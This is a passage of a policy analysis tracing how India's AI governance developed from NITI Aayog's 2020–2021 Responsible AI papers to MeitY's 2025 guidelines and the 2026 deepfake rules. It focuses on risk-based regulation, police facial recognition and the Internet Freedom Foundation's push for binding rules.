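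Satish and Syal took their central idea, that requirements should grow with the potential for harm, almost word for word from Germany's Data Ethics Commission. But they left out the ban at the top of the commission's scale, which BfDI, Germany's federal data protection commissioner, describes as covering uses with an unacceptable potential for damage. They also knew of the AI regulation that the European Commission proposed on 21 April 2021. Part 2 describes its proposed ban on a limited set of uses that contravene EU values or violate fundamental rights. Satish and Syal did not explain why India should not ban any uses outright.

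The rest of Part 2 does not fill the gap. Chapter 4 covers companies and research institutions but prohibits no product or line of research. The first appendix describes voluntary tools, such as Tamil Nadu's scorecard for checking AI systems before public release and the World Economic Forum's framework for healthcare chatbots. The second describes how Germany, the EU, the United States and Australia assess risk, but Part 2 includes no scale for India. ORF noted that NITI Aayog had not defined levels of risk or a way to score them, and called the proposal incomplete without such benchmarks. The council would have to write the list of high-risk uses with sectoral authorities (4.1.8), much as in the November draft.

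In Part 1, NITI Aayog used Clearview AI, an American face recognition company, as an example of a privacy risk. The company had collected over three billion images from social media to train a system that it offered to police, and civil groups objected to the possibility of mass surveillance. In Part 2, NITI Aayog listed face recognition among the uses of AI that uphold rights, because an Indian court had discussed it as a way to find missing people. Neither document explains when the police may use it.

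Satish and Syal came closest to proposing a law on policing in paragraph 3.15, where they observed that biometrics and predictive policing algorithms did not count as "electronic evidence" under the Indian Evidence Act, and that Parliament might need to amend the act or pass a new one. ORF read this passage as a proposal to legislate wherever the risk of harm is significant, such as when police try to predict who will commit a crime. That reading is generous, because the example is about which material a court may accept as evidence, and a law on that subject could leave the police free to use the same tools for surveillance.

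Part 2 also says little about systems already in use, and it contains no procedure for checking them against the principles or switching them off. ORF mentioned such systems in Delhi and Tamil Nadu, where schools take attendance by face recognition despite the privacy risks and the technology's difficulty in identifying children accurately.

### What happened to the ethical committees

The November draft's strongest safeguard for public bodies was the ethical committee, which would follow an AI system from purchase through operation. Part 1 keeps the committee in its self-assessment guide, which is voluntary, as it was in the July draft. The guide advises organisations to set up a committee of sector experts, social scientists and data experts at the start, have it assess the potential for harm, and have it review the system again before deployment.

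Part 2 cuts the description of the committee to one paragraph. Depending on the project, a public body may create "an institutional mechanism" to ensure that developers and operators follow the principles (3.45). It would be similar to the expert committees that already advise on complex projects, and the suggested members are technical, legal, sector and social science experts. Satish and Syal dropped the seat for a representative of the people who use the system and the detailed terms of reference, which had included a duty to document every review.

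They seem to have worried about red tape. Paragraph 3.43 warns against adding "more regulatory layers" to public procurement, which they described as already inefficient, and says the process should not cause delays or merely issue clearances. The worry is reasonable, since a slow committee could hold up a useful medical tool for months. But a public body could have reduced delay by sending only risky systems to full review, and the November draft already let the committee decide how much review each system needed. Removing the duty to document reviews saves little time and makes it much harder to find out later why officials approved a harmful system.

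Contracts get more attention. Procurement documents "must" deal with liability for uses of AI that violate the principles (3.44), and the government should make responsible practices a condition of its purchases (4.1.7). These terms could constrain companies even without an AI law, because a company that breaks a contract can lose money.

In Part 1, NITI Aayog described how the National Health Authority, which runs India's public health insurance scheme, uses AI to flag suspicious claims from hospitals. A flag never stops a patient's treatment. Investigators in the state examine it, and the hospital gets paid once they have resolved their queries. The tender gave 8 per cent of the marks for the bidder's ability to reduce false alarms and handle errors, and part of the vendor's payment depends on the share of flagged cases that turn out to be fraud. To stop the vendor from flagging very few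 cases, the contract also sets a minimum for the number and value of frauds it must find. This turns a principle about wrongful exclusion into terms that affect the vendor's income. But the patient is not a party to the contract, and the protection lasts only as long as the authority chooses to include it.

### Whether IFF influenced the result

Neither document's acknowledgements name IFF. Both thank Google, the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy and several government bodies, among others, and Part 1 also acknowledges legal input that Microsoft enabled. IFF's absence is weak evidence of whether its comments had any influence, because acknowledgements usually thank close collaborators and rarely list everyone who answered a consultation. In both documents, NITI Aayog mentioned public consultation but did not summarise the responses or say which suggestions it had accepted.

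The clearest improvement was in Part 1, which defined the principles better. IFF had commented on the enforcement draft, though its request for concrete principles applied to both documents. Mohandas and colleagues had responded directly to the July draft months earlier and asked NITI Aayog to frame the principles around human rights, so they are at least as likely to have prompted the change. NITI Aayog's staff may also have planned to write proper definitions all along, since the July draft was only a slide deck.

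NITI Aayog could have arrived at the same risk scheme without reading IFF's submission, because there are other possible sources for it. NASSCOM had recommended the German model in December 2020, and Part 2 borrows that model's language. The European Commission published its proposal after the November draft but before Part 2, and Part 2 describes the proposal twice.

The November draft's title referred to "Enforcement Mechanisms", while Part 2's refers to "Operationalizing Principles". This change is closer to a request from the industry group BSA than to anything IFF is known to have asked for. In January 2021, BSA had asked NITI Aayog to remove references to enforcement. But in February NITI Aayog was still promising that Part 2 would cover "enforcement mechanisms", and the word "enforcement" still appears in the text of Part 2 (1.4). BSA also wanted guidelines for public purchasing only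 in a narrow set of high-risk cases, but Part 2 recommends responsible practices for government purchases of AI generally.

NITI Aayog did not adopt any restrictions on particular uses of AI. Such restrictions would have been the best sign of IFF's influence, because they were not a main request in any other known response to the November draft.

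## The argument over binding rules from 2022 to 2026

In November 2022 NITI Aayog applied its seven principles to a real technology, facial recognition, for the first time. *Responsible AI for All* (2022), a draft discussion paper, was open for comment until 30 November. Its main case is Digi Yatra, a scheme that lets air passengers pass through Indian airports by showing their faces instead of documents. The Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, which had supplied two of the reviewers of the November 2020 draft, helped write the paper.

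### Digi Yatra as the test case

In its November 2020 draft, NITI Aayog said that phone unlocking and surveillance carried different risks but did not explain why. Its 2022 paper attributes the difference to the kind of matching. One-to-one checks, such as unlocking a phone, are usually done with the person's knowledge and a clear image, while one-to-many searches often have neither and produce more errors. NITI Aayog warned that errors in one-to-many searches by the police may lead to "gross violations of a person's right to life and liberty".

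Digi Yatra is much closer to phone unlocking. Passengers enrol through an app that stores a travel credential on their phone, and airport cameras verify their faces at each checkpoint. The airport deletes the facial data from its own database 24 hours after departure. The scheme is voluntary, and passengers who don't enrol can show documents to a security officer instead.

Even so, NITI Aayog found serious gaps in the scheme's written policy. Operators could change the deletion settings for security reasons and share passenger data with any security or government agency. The head of a family could apparently consent on behalf of a spouse or a dependent parent. NITI Aayog recommended explicit consent from every adult, an appeals process for complaints, and written rules on sharing data between agencies. It based the last recommendation on the seventh principle, on positive human values, which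 had been the vaguest in 2021.

NITI Aayog had an interest in Digi Yatra, the platform it was reviewing. In 2021 the foundation that runs Digi Yatra asked NITI Aayog to find a start-up to develop the platform, and NITI Aayog organised a competition to find one with Amazon Web Services and others.

The paper's general recommendations went further than anything in Part 2. NITI Aayog wanted a data protection law that would also bind state agencies, "including law enforcement". It wanted expert committees to oversee each use of facial recognition and publish annual reports. It also said that any government use must pass the test in *Puttaswamy*, the Supreme Court's 2017 privacy judgment, which requires a legal basis, a legitimate aim and proportionate means.

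### IFF's response

IFF replied on 28 November 2022 with Anupam Guha, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. According to Jain's summary, its main objection was that NITI Aayog had failed to assess the harms of police use of facial recognition. IFF's Project Panoptic, which tracks the technology in India, had counted at least 29 projects run by state and city police. The National Crime Records Bureau was also developing a national system.

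NITI Aayog described the dangers of police use at some length and named systems in Punjab, Gujarat and Tamil Nadu. But it checked only an airport scheme against each of the seven principles. That scheme was voluntary and had a manual alternative, which made it a fairly easy test, and passing it is little evidence that cameras people cannot avoid would pass too.

The two sides also disagreed about the remedy. IFF argued that even a data protection law that covered the police would not make their use of facial recognition safe, because policing in India is "inherently flawed" and the damage to people's rights would be irreversible. It asked for blanket bans on police facial recognition and on emotion recognition, which it called pseudoscience. It also asked for a case-by-case framework to decide which other public uses the state should allow.

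IFF argued partly on technical grounds. Facial recognition works by probability, so it will always make some errors, and it can fail abruptly on faces unlike those in its training data. IFF also saw little use in NITI Aayog's demand for "explainable" systems, because learning whether the software relied on the nose or the ears does not help an officer who has arrested the wrong person.

These arguments make a better case for strict limits than for a ban, because witnesses also make mistakes and software can improve. The argument from surveillance is more durable, because a more accurate system would cause fewer wrongful arrests but make it easier to identify everyone at a protest. Indian police have also used facial recognition to find missing children, and Jain's summary does not address the loss of this use under a blanket ban.

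IFF calculated that a 2 per cent error rate in Digi Yatra would leave about 1,886 passengers a day unverified at Bengaluru airport, which had handled 94,330 passengers on one day that October. That is an upper limit, because it assumes that every passenger uses the scheme, which is voluntary. IFF's point about transparency was stronger. NITI Aayog had praised Digi Yatra for disclosing how it worked, citing version 7.5 of its policy, but IFF could not find that version in any official public source and used version 5.2 instead.

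### What the later white paper changed

A revised version, Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's *Responsible AI for All* (2023), is dated June 2023, though NITI Aayog seems to have posted it only in 2024. It opens with a disclaimer that NITI Aayog, which paid for the study, is not responsible for its findings or opinions. The draft had no such disclaimer.

The largest change weakened the paper on the point that mattered most to IFF. The draft's long recommendation on data protection, including the call to bind the police, became a single sentence saying that MeitY "is involved in establishing the Data Protection Framework". MeitY was then preparing the bill that Parliament passed that August, which may explain the reluctance to prescribe its contents. The white paper also softened some of the advice on Digi Yatra. For example, it changed "must" to "may" in the recommendation that an agency take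 responsibility for standards on bias and errors.

Other changes moved closer to IFF's position. Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy extended most of the recommendations to private companies and added that rules should settle who is liable for harm. It wanted independent audits to back up explainability, and explanations that ordinary users could follow. It also acknowledged that nobody had yet studied in depth whether Digi Yatra improved service at the three airports then using it, a question IFF had wanted independently audited. But the recommendations on legislation still did not include a ban on police use.

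### The 2025 draft and IFF's reply

By 2025 MeitY had taken the lead. On 6 January that year it published a draft report on AI governance guidelines, written by a subcommittee of an advisory group under the government's Principal Scientific Adviser. The draft proposed a coordinating committee of ministries and regulators, a technical secretariat, a database of AI incidents and voluntary commitments by industry.

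At first, the public had 20 days to comment, fewer than the 27 that NITI Aayog originally allowed for its November 2020 draft. The Internet Freedom Foundation (2025) reported that MeitY extended the deadline after it and other groups complained. The foundation still objected that people could respond only through an online form and that the documents were in English, and it asked MeitY to publish every submission.

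IFF's proposals were now much more specific than in its 2020 notices. It wanted legislation to require external audits and assessments of an algorithm's impact. It also wanted specific legal mandates to put principles such as fairness into practice, and stricter treatment of high-risk systems, including those used in policing and welfare. It thought existing laws were inadequate because they assume that a human makes the decision and can miss "proxy discrimination", in which a system uses data that closely track caste or religion without recording either. The lending model that uses income but not caste might do this.

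In its summary of this reply, the Internet Freedom Foundation cited the EU's AI Act as a model for sorting uses by risk. It also complained that the draft included little about how to apply constitutional morality, the doctrine on which NITI Aayog had based its principles. The foundation did not repeat its call for a ban on police facial recognition in the summary.

### The guidelines of November 2025

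MeitY received more than 2,500 submissions and appointed a committee in July 2025 to review them and write the final text. The chairman, Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, and two other members had served on the subcommittee behind the January draft, so they were partly judging criticism of their own work. The rest of the committee included civil servants, a technology lawyer and a fellow of NITI Aayog, but nobody from a digital rights group.

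The result, *India AI Governance Guidelines* by Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), replaces NITI Aayog's seven principles with seven "sutras" adapted from a report for the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank:

1. trust
2. people first
3. innovation over restraint
4. fairness and equity
5. accountability
6. understandable by design
7. safety, resilience and sustainability

Privacy no longer has its own principle, and the sutras do not refer to the Constitution or fundamental rights. Under the third sutra, policymakers should prefer responsible innovation to caution when other things are equal. Because other things are rarely equal, the sutra settles few disputes, but it puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions.

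The guidelines rely mainly on voluntary measures, such as industry codes, technical standards and self-certification. Ravindran and colleagues proposed that companies adopting them receive public recognition, technical help and access to regulatory sandboxes. They asked companies to publish reports on the risks of their systems and give people ways to complain. A national database would collect reports of AI incidents, and companies could report their own failures without the threat of penalties.

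The committee left room for binding rules. It recommended that the government "mandate" complaint procedures, and it expected regulators to turn some voluntary measures into baseline requirements as the industry matured. It also suggested that MeitY publish a compliance schedule within nine to twelve months, a more definite timetable than NITI Aayog ever gave. But it advised regulators to avoid licences and mandatory approvals unless they were necessary. It listed an Indian system for classifying risk, which NITI Aayog had left unwritten in 2021, as work still to be done.

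Police appear in the guidelines mostly as investigators of crimes committed with AI. Ravindran and colleagues recommended training police to detect these crimes and developing tools to help them. The committee did not discuss limits on the police's own use of facial recognition.

### The bodies that replaced the council

The Council for Ethics and Technology seems never to have existed outside NITI Aayog's proposals. Ravindran and colleagues mapped the institutions responsible for AI governance, including standards bodies and NITI Aayog as an adviser, but did not list the council. They divided its proposed work among a new AI Governance Group, a new Technology and Policy Expert Committee, the recently created AI Safety Institute and existing agencies.

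| Council's role in the November 2020 draft | Main bodies responsible under the 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|
| Manage and update the principles | AI Governance Group, as part of overall policy |
| Research the issues AI raises | AI Safety Institute, with advice from the expert committee |
| Set standards for responsible behaviour | AI Safety Institute (drafts), Bureau of Indian Standards, Telecommunication Engineering Centre |
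| Widen access to tools and data | IndiaAI Mission, AI Safety Institute |
| Education and awareness | IndiaAI Mission, AI Safety Institute |
| Coordinate regulators | AI Governance Group |
| Represent India abroad | Ministry of External Affairs, AI Safety Institute |

The AI Governance Group could have more influence than the council, because the regulators and ministries with legal powers would sit on the group. The Principal Scientific Adviser would chair the group. It could issue guidelines on how to hold companies to existing law, though enforcement would stay with the sectoral regulators.

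It would also be less independent than the council NITI Aayog proposed, which was meant to include civil society groups and social scientists. The suggested members of the AI Governance Group all come from government, regulators and official advisory bodies. The expert committee would add engineers, lawyers, public administrators and national security specialists, but it reserves no seat for civil society. The group would include the Ministry of Home Affairs, which is responsible for the National Crime Records Bureau. A proposal to restrict police facial recognition would therefore have to overcome any objections from the ministry that is building the national system.

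### Whether existing law is enough

Ravindran and colleagues concluded that a separate AI law "is not needed given the current assessment of risks". They pointed out that many AI harms are already illegal. Someone who uses a deepfake to impersonate another person can be prosecuted under the Information Technology Act and the criminal code, whatever software they used. Consumer law and data protection law also apply to AI products. In their view, the main problem is slow and unpredictable enforcement, which a new statute would not fix.

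The committee also shared NITI Aayog's preference for sectoral regulators over a single AI authority. Where the law has a gap, Parliament can amend the relevant act. The committee's best example is the law against prenatal sex selection, which may need changes because AI models that analyse radiology images could reveal a foetus's sex. A general AI statute might easily have left out this risk.

Another argument against binding rules is that an AI statute written in 2025 could become outdated as quickly as the Information Technology Act of 2000. That Act's category of "intermediary" covers search engines and even cyber cafes but fits generative AI badly. India also has little systematic evidence of which harms are common, and many officials lack the technical knowledge to assess AI systems. Detailed duties that nobody can check would burden honest small companies and do little to stop careless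 ones. Other countries are also cautious. Singapore relies on voluntary frameworks, and Japan's 2025 AI law works through non-binding guidelines.

This is a strong case against a long, detailed code, but a less convincing one against a few lasting duties, such as telling people that a model rejected their loan application. Existing remedies are of little use to someone who does not know that a model made the decision. The committee itself wanted clearer rules on liability, so it did not think existing law was complete.

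The argument is weakest when applied to the police. The *Puttaswamy* test already binds them, and a court could strike down a surveillance system that fails it. But someone must first discover the system and bring a case, usually after the police have begun using it. Data protection law should fill that gap but largely does not.

### The law as it developed into 2026

Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023. IFF had warned in 2022 that the draft bill would let the central government exempt its own agencies, and the final act kept that power. Section 17 allows the government to exempt any state body it names, on grounds that include national security and public order. The section also exempts data processing to prevent, detect or investigate crime from most of the act's duties, so a police force may not need to be named. NITI Aayog's 2022 draft had asked for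 a data protection law that bound state agencies.

The act was also slow to take effect. When Ravindran and colleagues cited it as part of the existing law that they said made an AI statute unnecessary, its main provisions were not yet in force. The government issued the implementing rules later in November 2025 but gave companies until May 2027 to meet most of their obligations. In July 2020, NITI Aayog had similarly counted an unpassed privacy bill among India's protections.

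The government acted faster on deepfakes. In February 2026 MeitY amended the rules for online platforms under the Information Technology Act. Services that create synthetic audio or video must label it, and large social media platforms must ask users to declare such content and must check those declarations. Platforms now have three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful material after a court or government order.

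The amendment supports the government's claim that it can impose binding duties on AI without a general AI law. It also weakens the claim that India needs more evidence before it can regulate, because MeitY acted without waiting for the incident database. IFF opposed the three-hour limit, arguing that it would leave little time for human review and push platforms to remove lawful content. IFF has never supported all binding rules, and judges them by whether they protect people's rights.

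A general law has made less progress. In December 2025 Bharti Pardhi, a member of parliament from the ruling party, introduced a bill to create a statutory ethics committee for AI and allow fines of up to 50 million rupees. It was a private member's bill without the government's backing, and Parliament almost never passes such bills.
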